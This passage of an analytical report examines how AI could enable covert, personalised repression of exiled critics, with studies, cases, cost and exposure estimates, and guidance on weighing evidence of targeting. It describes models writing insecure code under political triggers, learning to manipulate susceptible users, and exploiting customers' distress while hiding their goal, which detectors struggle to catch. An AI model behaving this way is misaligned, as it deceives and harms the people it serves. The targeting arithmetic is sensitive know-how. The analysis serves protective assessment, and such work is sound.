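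CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line may have given words such as "Falun Gong" negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of spillover "emergent misalignment".

The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, which covers earlier results CrowdStrike released in September 2025, mentions two other explanations. DeepSeek's rules could call for weaker answers to certain groups, or the training data could contain little good code from places like Tibet. In those tests, the rate of insecure or faulty code rose from about 23 percent to more than 42 percent for projects linked to Islamic State. Part of the pattern may therefore be a general reaction to groups that the training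 data describes as dangerous. DeepSeek had not responded when Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* appeared.

The Tibet figure also reflects a change in both the place and the type of system. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, offered only a guess about how the model performed on industrial control systems elsewhere. If such systems are harder to program safely, Tibet may account for less of the increase than it seems to.

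One attempt to repeat the result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, reported no noticeable difference between two political triggers and a neutral one. But 20 tasks run five times each gave only 100 answers per trigger, too few to settle the matter, since chance could easily hide a difference of eight points. The grader also rated 85 percent of the ordinary answers as vulnerable, which left little room for the triggers to raise the rate. gersonkroiz noted that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design and that the replication team had no security background.

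CrowdStrike's experiment thus shows that political context can make a model's code less secure, though no one has independently confirmed the result so far. None of the experiment's triggers named a private individual. Insecure code could still harm a member of a disfavoured group without anyone having singled her out, but that would be discrimination, not covert personalized repression.

### Using what a customer reveals

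A model can also learn to pick out individuals. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist, and some users rewarded it for encouraging habits such as drug use. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed nothing unusual.

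The researchers had made susceptible users fairly easy to identify by writing hints of gullibility into those users' descriptions. But the model targeted them because the training rewarded it, without anyone telling it to.

Two years later, in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that a sentence in the system instructions can have a similar effect without special training. They tested 15 models as customer service assistants in 540 invented situations, such as an airline passenger choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. They first recorded which option each model recommended by itself, then told it to get the customer to take the other one.

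Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 of those used the customer's distress or money trouble to do it. In the airline example, an assistant that had always recommended the refund now gave the passenger's tight finances as a reason to take the smaller voucher. Across the nine open-weight models, mentioning money trouble rather than saying money was no issue raised the rate of such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which pushed the company's option in at most 2.1 percent of its replies.

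Jiang and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could detect this from the conversation. Detectors trained for the purpose recognised exploitative replies with 79 percent accuracy. It was much harder to tell whether the company had ordered the push or the model had produced it unprompted. When the assistant had been instructed to hide its goal, the detectors scored 53 percent, where guessing would score 50. Training them on more varied examples raised the score to 84 percent. Selma's chat transcripts might therefore show that an assistant had exploited her worries, but not who was responsible.

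*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used real customers instead of the scripted ones in these tests. In the study, 2,012 readers chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2 percent did.

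When the chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing, the share fell to 40.7 percent, but readers identified the promoted books with only 9.5 percent accuracy. Choosing a book matters little, and readers may care less about it than Selma would about a visa. Still, hidden steering would suit an attacker who wanted her to accept a bad settlement or miss an appeal, and it would only have to work once.

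### Wearing someone down

A more patient attacker might want the assistant to persuade Selma that her work is pointless. Tailoring the arguments to her may help less than expected. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested three methods of tailoring, using facts such as a participant's age, party and existing opinions. According to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), tailoring had a small effect in that study compared with the model's training or its instructions on how to argue.

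*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment with 407 people in which an assistant argued against an expert's recommendation in an invented scenario. The results suggest that people defer to the assistant more than to the expert, even when the assistant has no information about them. Other results suggest that tailoring arguments to a person makes them more persuasive. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites short online debates in which an AI given its opponent's demographic profile changed minds more often than human debaters did.

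A secret police file would hold facts more useful for targeting someone than their age and political party. Jiang and colleagues' results on financial trouble suggest that an assistant may be able to make more use of a person's debt than of their voting record, but nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

How long the effect of a single conversation lasts varies a good deal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that when participants were contacted again in September 2026, the AI's effect had shrunk to about 14 percent of its original size. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), shifts in moral judgment lasted at least two weeks.

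Repeating the message might make up for this fading. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the best test so far in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 people used for four weeks without any persuasion. It then began to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Over the next eight weeks, this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single open conversation about the subject at the end moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

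The chatbot had few opportunities for hidden persuasion. It raised the subject in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was meant to persuade never encountered it. This doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose conversations offered more opportunities were no more persuaded, and weekly surveys showed no clear increase in persuasion over time. The targeted users were also slightly more likely than others to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

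Someone targeting Selma could in some ways do better than Velez and colleagues did. She probably talks to her assistant about her work every day, which would give an attacker many opportunities, and the attacker could be less restrained than they were. Still, their result is evidence against the idea that the effects of subtle hints simply add up.

Evidence about mood and attachment is more limited. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. How close people felt to the model depended more on repeated use than on whether it had any information about them. They also cite a longer trial in which giving a chatbot access to earlier conversations did not affect users' emotional health but made them more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend.

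None of these researchers tried to demoralise anyone, and an ethics board would probably not let them try for months. Some people have been harmed in long conversations with chatbots that reinforced their delusions, but nobody had designed those chatbots to harm them. The claim that an assistant could be used to demoralise a chosen person is still an inference, and the long trials give it little support.

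### Red health codes in Henan

An attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone when software decides what a person may do. The clearest documented case is from Henan province in China. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people across the country needed a green code on their phones to enter public places. A red code, meant for infected people and their close contacts, kept them from moving around.

In April 2022, four small banks in Henan province stopped paying out deposits. Customers began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest, and in June many of their health codes turned red. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* gives the official count as 1,317 depositors with red codes, only 446 of whom were in the city. The others had scanned a Zhengzhou code from elsewhere.

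The depositors worked out what was happening by comparing their experiences. According to Global Times, one man's health code turned red after he scanned a code for an exit of Zhengzhou station that someone had shared in a chat group. A woman who scanned the same code from her home in another city also turned red, which an infection at the station could not explain. Two depositors who had travelled with relatives told Sixth Tone that only their own codes changed. SHINE's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* adds that some people arrived with green codes, which turned red once the authorities identified them as depositors with a grievance.

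The comparisons were imperfect, since one depositor said that the codes of four relatives registered in her household had also turned red. But her family's codes turned green again on the day of intensive media coverage, and the reports together were hard to reconcile with a health measure.

On 22 June, the city's disciplinary authorities announced that they had punished five officials. Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, who held senior posts in the city's pandemic command, had decided on the red codes without authorisation and ordered the other three to carry out the decision. Feng lost his position and his party title, and Zhang was demoted. The three who followed the order included the director of an office for "stability maintenance" and an employee of the city's data bureau.

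The party, not a court, imposed these punishments. The announcement did not explain how officials had obtained the bank customers' names. The following month, Sixth Tone reported that red codes were still appearing on depositors' phones.

The officials wanted to stop a protest, so they chose their targets from a list and hid their reason behind a medical rule. Their method was cruder than Zersetzung because they did not tailor the harm to anyone's life. It also did not stay secret, largely because it hit more than a thousand people who were already talking to each other. If the officials had turned only one person's code red, she would probably have assumed that she had been near an infected person.

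Other services make similar decisions about accounts, payments, permits and applications. A bank can lock an account for an identity check, and a permit office can ask for one more document. Some secrecy about the reasons is legitimate. In many countries, for example, the law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported a suspicious payment. The way such checks work suggests that an attacker could exploit this secrecy by giving the bank a false tip, much as operators send platforms false complaints. The customer sees only the result, so an investigator would need to find out what triggered the check.

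### Faults in the home

Stasi officers had to enter a woman's flat to unsettle her by moving her belongings. Connected devices allow similar harassment from a distance, and the closest observed cases involve abusive partners. The person who installs a couple's thermostat, locks and speakers often holds the main account and may keep it after moving out. Survivors have described heating that changes by itself, door codes that stop working and music that starts in an empty room. Each incident looks like a technical fault, and a victim who complains about all of them can sound confused.

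Device accounts may keep a record of commands and usually list the people who have access. An investigator should save the record and the list before changing anything. Removing an abuser's access can alert and provoke him, so a survivor may need a safety plan first.

These cases show that someone can harass a person at home and make it look like a malfunction, but they are only modest evidence that a security agency could do the same. An abusive partner has usually lived in the home, chosen the passwords and learned the other person's routines, whereas a foreign agency would have to break into the account or recruit someone close to the target.

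### A month of small failures

Suppose all of the following happens to Selma within a month. The labels describe each kind of event in general, not her case.

| Day | What happens | Level of support |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Her assistant summarises her email and leaves out a grant deadline. | *Inferred.* Assistants make such mistakes by accident, and nobody has shown one doing this to a chosen user on instruction. |
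| 5 | The assistant writes a contact form for her site with a security hole. | *Shown possible*, through planted memories. The effect of political context still needs confirmation. |
| 9 | A funder's assistant mentions an old plagiarism charge it found on several new websites. | *Documented* that operators plant false stories about dissidents; *inferred* that an assistant would repeat this one. |
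| 12 | An airline's assistant talks her out of a refund after she mentions money trouble. | *Shown possible* with scripted customers. |
| 15 | Her assistant's answers about her home country break off with an error message. | *Documented* for sensitive topics; *inferred* for one chosen user. |
| 19 | At a train station, an app wrongly marks her as barred from travelling, on the day of a protest. | *Documented* in Henan, where officials did this to a group. |
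| 22 | Her bank locks her account for an identity check. | *Documented* as an ordinary event; *inferred* as the result of a false tip. |
| 26 | Her heating switches off several nights in a row. | *Documented* among abusive partners; *inferred* for a security agency. |
| 30 | She realises that her assistant has been suggesting for weeks that she find a quieter job. | *Inferred*, with the best long trial pointing to a weak effect. |

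The claim that one office arranged all of the month's events is also an inference, weaker than most of the lines in the table. Different companies run the assistant, the airline's chat, the bank and the heating, so Selma's old government would need a separate way into each service. Each insider, false tip or stolen password would create another record for an investigator to find.

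## Estimating how many people could be targeted

No agency has published what it costs to covertly disrupt one person's life, so any estimate of how many people an agency could target must rely on assumptions. The calculation below is illustrative and original to this report, with each assumption listed so that readers with better figures can replace it. Staff time, computing costs and the risk of discovery could each limit the number of targets.

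### From three officers per case

The Stasi had roughly 5,000 cases a year and assigned about three officers to each, for a total of 15,000 assignments. An assignment was not necessarily a full-time post, because an officer could work on several cases and a case could be inactive for weeks. If every assignment was full-time, each case needed three officers. If the average assignment took a fifth of an officer's time, each case needed the equivalent of 0.6 full-time officers, or 3,000 across all cases. The true figure is probably between 0.6 and three officers per case, not counting the informers, clerks and teachers who did much of the work.

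### What one target costs per day

The work on one target consists of reading, planning, acting and human review. AI companies charge for the first three by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Suppose software reads 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, of new material about each target every day. That is the length of a novel and would cover the target's posts, the replies to them, several group chats and any intercepted mail. The software also rereads the target's file to plan, and it acts by writing messages or complaints and reading the responses.

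The table assumes a price of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, which is in the range of commercial prices for strong models. It also assumes that an officer costs $30 an hour, including office and pension.

| Task | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per target per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading new material | 100,000 | 2,000 | $0.55 |
| Planning | 100,000 | 6,000 | $0.65 |
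| Acting | 200,000 | 12,000 | $1.30 |
| Ten minutes of human review | – | – | $5.00 |

The total is $7.50 per target per day, and two thirds of it pays for the officer. With 100,000 targets, the models would cost $250,000 a day, or about $91 million a year. A large security service could afford that, but a small one might not be able to.

The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling steeply for years. If it fell by another factor of ten, the models would cost 25 cents per target per day and review would make up 95 percent of the total. But an agency that read ten times as much new material, for example by transcribing every phone call, would pay $5.50 per target per day for reading alone at the assumed prices, slightly more than for review. Review would become the larger cost again once prices fell further.

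Reading the collected data used to be a much bigger obstacle. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that when Edward Snowden revealed mass data collection by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the agency could point to little more than its programme having helped to catch one $8,500 donation to a Somali terror group. The NSA could collect far more than it could analyse. Ball argues that policy and budgets are now the only limits on pervasive surveillance. That may be true of watching people, but interfering in their lives requires more decisions, and someone has to check them.

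### How many people one officer can check

At ten minutes a day per target, an officer on an eight-hour shift can cover 48 people. An agency with 100,000 targets would need about 2,080 officers on duty every day. If each officer worked 220 days a year, it would have to employ nearly 3,500.

| Review per target per day | Targets per officer | Officers on duty for 100,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 | 12,500 |
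| 10 minutes | 48 | about 2,080 |
| 1 minute | 480 | about 210 |
| None | No limit from review | 0 |

On the ten-minute assumption, each target requires about a fiftieth of an officer's time, compared with 0.6 to three full-time officers under the Stasi. Automation would let the same staff handle roughly 30 to 140 times as many people. This comparison overstates the gain because it omits work that people must still do, such as calling a landlord or recruiting someone inside a bank. Two hours of such work per target each month would add four minutes a day and cut the number of targets per officer from 48 to 34.

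Nobody knows how long a real agency would spend on review, but one of Anthropic's cases offers a hint. The Chinese religious affairs office produced thousands of investigations a month, and Anthropic says one operator ran the workflow. If "thousands" means 3,000 and the operator works 20 eight-hour days a month, that leaves about three minutes for each investigation. But the operator was compiling dossiers, and a mistake in a dossier is easier to correct than one in a forged letter that has already been sent.

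Hackers have automated the acting stage further. Anthropic found that AI carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations described in its September report, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that single operators handled dozens of victims in parallel. That is close to the 48 in the table, but it only weakly supports the estimate because breaking into a company is a different task from disrupting someone's career.

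### What happens without review

An agency could skip review, and staff time would then hardly limit the number of targets, but the software's mistakes would reach the outside world. Suppose the software takes five actions a day against each of 100,000 people, and one action in a thousand goes visibly wrong, such as when a message goes to someone with the same name as the target, or when the software impersonates a friend and contradicts what the real friend said the day before. That would make 500 visible mistakes a day, or 50 if reviewers caught nine in ten.

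The agent in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test made a mistake of this kind when it targeted two unconnected developers. A secret police force that made the same mistake would harass strangers and leave them with evidence.

An unreviewed system would also make mistakes in choosing targets. A country might have 50 million adults, 10,000 of whom organise opposition. A system that recognises 90 percent of the organisers and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else would flag 9,000 organisers and about 500,000 other people. More than 98 percent of its targets would not be organisers, and some would be loyal supporters of the government.

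In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the political scientists Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian call the underlying problem the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". They argue that if a ruler lowers the threshold for treating someone as a risk, the state punishes more innocent people and provokes a backlash, but if the ruler raises it, the state misses real opponents. They describe cycles of tightening and sudden loosening, citing the end of China's "zero covid" policy in late 2022. In their view, better engineering can't remove the dilemma, because real threats are rare, people adapt to surveillance and officials manipulate the figures their superiors judge them by.

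The calibration dilemma applies mainly to agencies that use software to find their opponents. Selma publishes under her own name, so her old government doesn't need a prediction to find her. An agency working from a list of known critics avoids most selection errors, but in most countries such a list has far fewer than 100,000 names. The dilemma therefore limits very large programmes far more than small ones.

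Review may also catch fewer errors than the table implies. An officer who approves a plan every ten minutes depends on the software's own summary of the target and will probably start approving plans by habit.

### The cost of secrecy

Covert repression also becomes harder to keep secret with each additional target. Suppose each target has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of exposing the whole programme, perhaps by keeping a forged letter or finding a journalist who investigates. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* targets exposes it within a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

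| Targets | Chance of exposure in one year |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% |

Running a programme for longer raises the chance of exposure in the same way as adding targets. A programme with 1,000 targets that runs for ten years also has a 63 percent chance of exposure.

The risk of 1 in 10,000 per target is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At that risk, an agency willing to accept a 10 percent chance of exposure each year could target about 1,050 people. It could target only about 105 if the risk were 1 in 1,000, and about 10,500 if it were 1 in 100,000.

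Treating targets as independent is also a simplification. Victims who know each other can compare their experiences, as the bank depositors in Henan did, so ten targets in one exile community are riskier for the agency than ten strangers. The number of possible comparisons grows faster than the number of targets: a hundred people form 4,950 pairs, while a thousand form almost half a million, although most of those pairs will never speak. But if the agency relies on the same hidden flaw in a platform for all its targets, the programme may stay secret for years and then come to light all at once.

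A single insider can expose the whole operation, however few people it targets. If each staff member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking per year, the chance of a leak that year is 88 percent with a staff of 2,080 and 2 percent with a staff of 20. The Stasi needed thousands of officers and informers, any of whom could have talked. Automation may therefore do more to keep such an operation secret than to reduce its cost.

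Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes why this attracts rulers, whose subordinates "shirk, steal, lie, leak, or conspire". AI can help a ruler watch or replace them, but he then depends on a few engineers whose work he cannot judge and who could change what the system flags without anyone in the palace noticing. Gunitsky adds that most autocracies would have to rent advanced AI from abroad, which would make foreign companies possible witnesses. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids that risk.

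Rulers can also make leaking more dangerous. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that AI lets illiberal leaders find and punish disloyal officials by combining records that used to sit in separate systems. This could deter a clerk from copying a file. But such surveillance doesn't always work. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust that cross-checked more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

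### Does better surveillance lead to more repression?

The arithmetic shows how many people an agency could afford to target, but an agency might use cheaper methods to save money and keep targeting the same people. Anthropic's Jacob Klein described the trend this way to Axios. Older research suggests that the number of people targeted can still rise.

Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that a dictator doesn't know who his most determined opponents are, because people hide their views. The dictator therefore spends money on benefits for everyone, to keep moderate citizens from joining a protest. Surveillance that reveals the determined opponents makes it cheaper to repress them individually. Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that reached different counties at different times.

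Public security spending rose by 3.6 to 11.6 percent more in counties that completed the first phase early than elsewhere, while welfare spending grew less. That phase consisted largely of population databases and identity tracking. The second phase installed street cameras in 660 pilot counties, where the number of recorded political prisoners almost doubled relative to other counties. The average was only 0.13 prisoners per county per year, so the increase of about 0.1 comes to roughly 60 extra prisoners a year across all the pilot counties.

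By 2017 the difference between pilot and other counties had disappeared. Xu suggests that local governments may have already arrested most dissidents, or that citizens had learned to hide, but could not test either explanation. The study also measured open imprisonment and predates today's language models. It is fairly good evidence that better information can increase targeted repression, but it provides no direct evidence about covert repression.

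*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a game-theoretic model. In the model, technology helps both protesters and the state, but it may still strengthen authoritarian control overall because it makes preventive repression easier.

A government can also harm very large numbers of people without much technology. Xu reports that Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office in 2004, and distributed the list through the bureaucracy with a simple program called Maisanta. After the list came out, the earnings of those identified as opponents fell by 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. This was neither tailored nor well hidden, so it was not covert personalized repression. But it shows that the limits in the earlier tables apply to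 individual attention and secrecy, and that a government can reach millions of people if it gives up both.

More recent evidence indicates that surveillance still involves people. In *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026), the sociologist Han Zhang analysed 51,611 Chinese government procurement contracts. Cities that digitally monitored their own grid workers, the low-level staff who watch over households and mediate disputes, had fewer protests. The workers had to carry phones that tracked their movements and upload photographs to prove they were on patrol. If software could do their job alone, cities would have less reason to check whether they turned up.

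### The case that AI helps repression less than it seems

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, takes this point further, arguing that "seeing is not enforcing" because the people who carry out coercion can shirk, defect or disobey. The argument has less force for covert repression, because filing a false complaint or reducing someone's ranking doesn't require sending a police officer. But the argument still applies fully to a rumour in someone's home town, or to any service the agency doesn't control.

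The information may also be poor. Research described in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) found that AI in China censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression in the past, and that more data could not easily fix this. A system looking for Selma's weak points would similarly find little useful information if fear had stopped her from discussing her debts and doubts online.

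In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out that recorded dissent in China has continued to rise even as digital control has deepened, though they acknowledge that surveillance may still be suppressing some protest. They expect AI to help governments that are becoming authoritarian more than those with long-established systems of control, because the newcomers can now buy what China took decades to build. An assessor who looks only at China, Russia and Iran could therefore miss new attackers.

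Evidence on propaganda is also a reason for caution. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that AI had made influence campaigns faster and larger, but *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) notes that their effect on public opinion is still uncertain. This is a reason to doubt that large smear campaigns would work, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an accusation sent to a single employer would.

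A more basic objection is that open repression often spreads fear with less effort, since hidden harm deters hardly anyone but its victim. An arrest that 10,000 people hear about takes as much work as one that nobody hears about. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) surveyed more than 500 Chinese students and found that digital and in-person surveillance both deter civic participation because people fear targeted repression. *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* (*Political Psychology*, 2026), a study of China, found that monitoring makes people more compliant but that the effect weakens as they get used to it.

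Rulers can also exaggerate what their systems can do, which Anastasopoulos and Lian call the "panopticon bluff". In the University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, Anastasopoulos says the power of AI for such rulers often lies in the perception that it sees everything. The same bluff could work for covert repression. If exiles believe their old government can quietly ruin anyone, a few hundred real victims might be enough to silence many more people. A rights group that published the largest number in these tables as a finding would help that government by reinforcing this belief.

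### Which limits will last

Better models will weaken some of these limits. Models can already read and translate cheaply, and falling prices will make planning and acting cheap too. As models make fewer mistakes, an agency will probably accept one minute of review per target instead of ten, which alone would raise the number of targets per officer from 48 to 480. An assessor should therefore not count on a shortage of staff to protect people for long.

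Other limits depend less on the model. A more capable system still needs separate access to each service that Selma uses. Better predictions would reduce the number of innocent people flagged, but they can't reveal opinions that people never express. Victims can still compare their experiences, and a single engineer can still copy the files.

The risk of exposure is thus the tighter limit for an agency that needs secrecy, and it suggests a range of a hundred to ten thousand targets, with a middle estimate of about a thousand. An agency that doesn't mind being suspected, as long as nobody can prove anything, could target tens of thousands. Both ranges are inferred, and the first depends mostly on the guessed risk per target. A thousand targets would be a tiny share of most countries' populations but could include most of the journalists and organisers in an exile community.

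## Judging whether one person is being targeted

Someone who suspects covert repression can see what has gone wrong in her life but not what would have happened without an attacker. Selma, the exiled journalist, knows that her bank locked her account in the week she was due to publish, but she can't tell whether it would have done so anyway.

The method also makes complaints sound irrational, because only the complainant's explanation connects a locked account, a missing email and a cold flat. Victims of the Stasi such as Jürgen Fuchs could not prove their claims to people who doubted them until its files were opened. But many people who report similar experiences today are mistaken, and some of them are ill. People who are targeted and people who are mistaken are both often frightened and exhausted, and thinking harder will not tell either group whether they are being targeted.

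### What one sign is worth

Suppose a sign appears in 90 percent of targeted people and only 1 percent of everyone else. Even with a sign this strong, the probability that a person who has it is a target depends on the base rate. When the base rate is used as the starting probability for one person, it is called the prior.

For a random user, the prior might be 1 in 100,000. Among 100,000 such users there is one target, who has a 90 percent chance of showing the sign. About 1,000 of the others show it too. A random user with the sign therefore has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being a target.

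For an exiled journalist, the prior might be 1 in 50. Out of 1,000 exiled journalists, 20 would then be targets, and 18 of those would show the sign. About 10 of the 980 who are not targets would also show it. An exiled journalist who shows the sign therefore has a chance of about 18 in 28, or 65 percent, of being a target.

If *p* is the prior probability that a person is being targeted, *a* is the share of targets who show the sign and *b* is the share of everyone else who show it, the probability that a person with the sign is being targeted is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

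The same evidence should barely worry a random user but seriously concern Selma. If a help desk dismissed reports from exiled journalists who show this sign, as it has learned to do with the general public, it would be wrong about most of them. Even so, a 65 percent probability is far too low to justify accusing anyone.

Few real signs are this informative. If 5 percent of untargeted journalists showed the sign instead of 1 percent, the probability that Selma is being targeted would drop from 65 to 27 percent. Probably far more than 5 percent of untargeted journalists have a month of falling views.

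### Where a prior can come from

The simplest prior is the estimated number of targets divided by the size of the group they come from. An agency with 1,000 targets in a population of 100 million gives a prior of 1 in 100,000. If 500 of those targets are among 25,000 exiled journalists and organisers, the prior for that group is 1 in 50. These numbers are illustrative, but the prior for such a group is fairly sure to be much higher than for the whole population, because agencies choose people for their political activity.

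Facts about the individual can raise the prior further, for example if officials have questioned her relatives, investigators have confirmed an attack on a close colleague, or a company has warned her that state hackers were targeting her account. The misfortunes under investigation must not raise the prior, because the assessor would then be counting them twice. The assessor should write down the prior before looking at the evidence and repeat the calculation with a higher and a lower prior.

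### When several signs have one cause

A second sign of the same quality would be strong evidence if it were independent of the first, but often it isn't. One mistaken spam label could lower Selma's views, hide her replies and remove her from search results, which would look like three attacks. The last column of the table assumes that when the first sign has an innocent cause, the same cause also produces the second sign half the time.

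| Prior | One sign | Two independent signs | Two signs that can share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 7.5% | 1 in 620 |
| 1 in 500 | 15% | 94% | 25% |
| 1 in 50 | 65% | 99% | 77% |

A second sign of targeting multiplies the odds by 90 if it is independent of the first, but by only 1.8 if the two could share a cause. An investigator should therefore ask how many separate causes are needed to explain the events, since there may be far fewer causes than events.

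A rare mishap is much better evidence of targeting if someone named it in advance than if they noticed it only afterward. A person who watches for 100 kinds of mishap, each with an independent 1 percent chance of happening in a given month, has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one that month.

### People who believe a group is stalking them

Some people believe that a large, organised group is following and harassing them. They often call this "gang-stalking" and themselves "targeted individuals". In 2015, Lorraine Sheridan and David James published an early study of such reports, based on an anonymous online questionnaire completed by 1,040 self-described stalking victims. The 12.3 percent who reported stalking by a group scored higher for depression and post-traumatic symptoms than those who reported a single stalker, and their work and social lives had suffered more.

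*The Phenomenology of Group Stalking (‘Gang-Stalking’)* (Sheridan, James and Roth, 2020) analysed 50 accounts published online. Ninety-four percent described being followed or kept under surveillance, and 80 percent described a conspiracy, typically involving several agencies. Only 20 of the 50 gave a reason for the stalking, and none of them named a particular person as responsible. None of the 50 said the stalking had ended. Forty-two percent reported psychological damage, and 34 percent reported isolation and loneliness. Sixteen percent expressed hatred or violent impulses, although the researchers say serious violence appears to be rare.

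They estimate that 0.66 percent of women and 0.17 percent of men in Western countries may have this experience at some point in their lives. These figures are rough. Multiplying their 12 percent share of stalking reports by their stalking rates of 8 percent for women and 2 percent for men gives about 1 percent and 0.24 percent instead. The 12 percent also comes from people who chose to answer a questionnaire.

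Even the lower estimates imply about 415,000 people in an adult population of 100 million, compared with perhaps 1,000 targets of a covert programme. A platform's general help desk, unlike a helpline for exiled journalists, should therefore expect most such reports to come from people whom no agency is targeting.

For *Linguistic Analysis of Online Communication About a Novel Persecutory Belief System (Gangstalking)* (2021), Lustig, Brookes and Hunt studied 2,749 posts on a gangstalking forum with about 14,000 members. The members typically experienced harassment as a build-up of small acts, such as a cough or a dirty look from a stranger. They worried a good deal about collecting evidence that would convince others. People who believe they are being gangstalked often think the aim is to make them look mentally ill so that nobody believes them. Forum members sometimes called another member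 ill if that person's account seemed too extreme.

### How anyone decides that a belief is a delusion

Under a common definition, a delusion is a fixed belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence. Lustig and colleagues note that attempts to define delusion precisely have been problematic, and report that psychiatrists frequently diagnose a psychotic illness in targeted individuals who come to them.

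In the 2020 study, two researchers included an account if it was long enough and its writer claimed to be a victim. They did not try to establish which accounts were true. Some of what the accounts describe is strong evidence of a delusion, because no known technology can do it. For example, forty percent of the accounts mentioned remote or mind control.

The other contents of these claims don't help in deciding whether someone is being targeted. Thirty-eight percent mentioned hacking, 34 percent slander and 34 percent secret entry into the home. One writer said that intruders took nothing and only moved a few things around, which is what Stasi officers did to the young woman who thought she was having a nervous breakdown. Zersetzung can also be described as a build-up of small, deniable acts meant to make the victim look unstable. Where covert harassment exists, a clinician can't tell from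 how such a claim sounds whether it is false.

The case report *When Delusion Becomes Reality* shows that clinicians can mistake a true belief for a delusion even when no covert state action is involved. For six years, clinicians treated a woman's belief that her husband was unfaithful as a delusion. They took his consistent denials and her lack of hard evidence as confirmation. After her first session of electroconvulsive therapy, he confessed to a relationship of more than five years and a secret second marriage. He had been the main source of information about her, although he had the most to hide.

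This single case doesn't suggest that most such diagnoses are wrong, but it shows that a denial from the suspected party is weak evidence. *Paranoid atmospheres* argues that psychiatrists must stay open to alternative explanations, or their judgment will mirror the patient's certainty. The same applies to a platform employee who has decided that a user is paranoid.

Someone can have a psychotic illness and also be the target of real harassment. The illness might even attract harassment, because an attacker looking for weak points would see that few people would believe the victim. Someone under real attack can also come to blame the attacker for unrelated events. A diagnosis therefore can't settle whether a particular event happened.

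### Chatbots that confirm persecution

"AI psychosis" is an informal label, not a diagnosis, for delusions that begin or worsen during heavy use of a chatbot. The most systematic clinical evidence comes from hospital records. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a screening of the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients, which found 38 for whom chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often worse delusions. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, says chatbots' tendency to agree with users appears to strengthen delusions such as paranoia. The study could find only cases that staff had written down, and it did not prove that the chatbots were the cause.

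*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* examined 73 patients with psychosis at Vanderbilt University Medical Center whose records mentioned AI. Raters judged that 28 had AI psychosis. Of these, 61 percent were in their first psychotic episode, and AI had amplified an existing problem in 64 percent. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI, but their records did not show that they had talked to a chatbot. People can thus have delusions about AI simply because they have heard of it.

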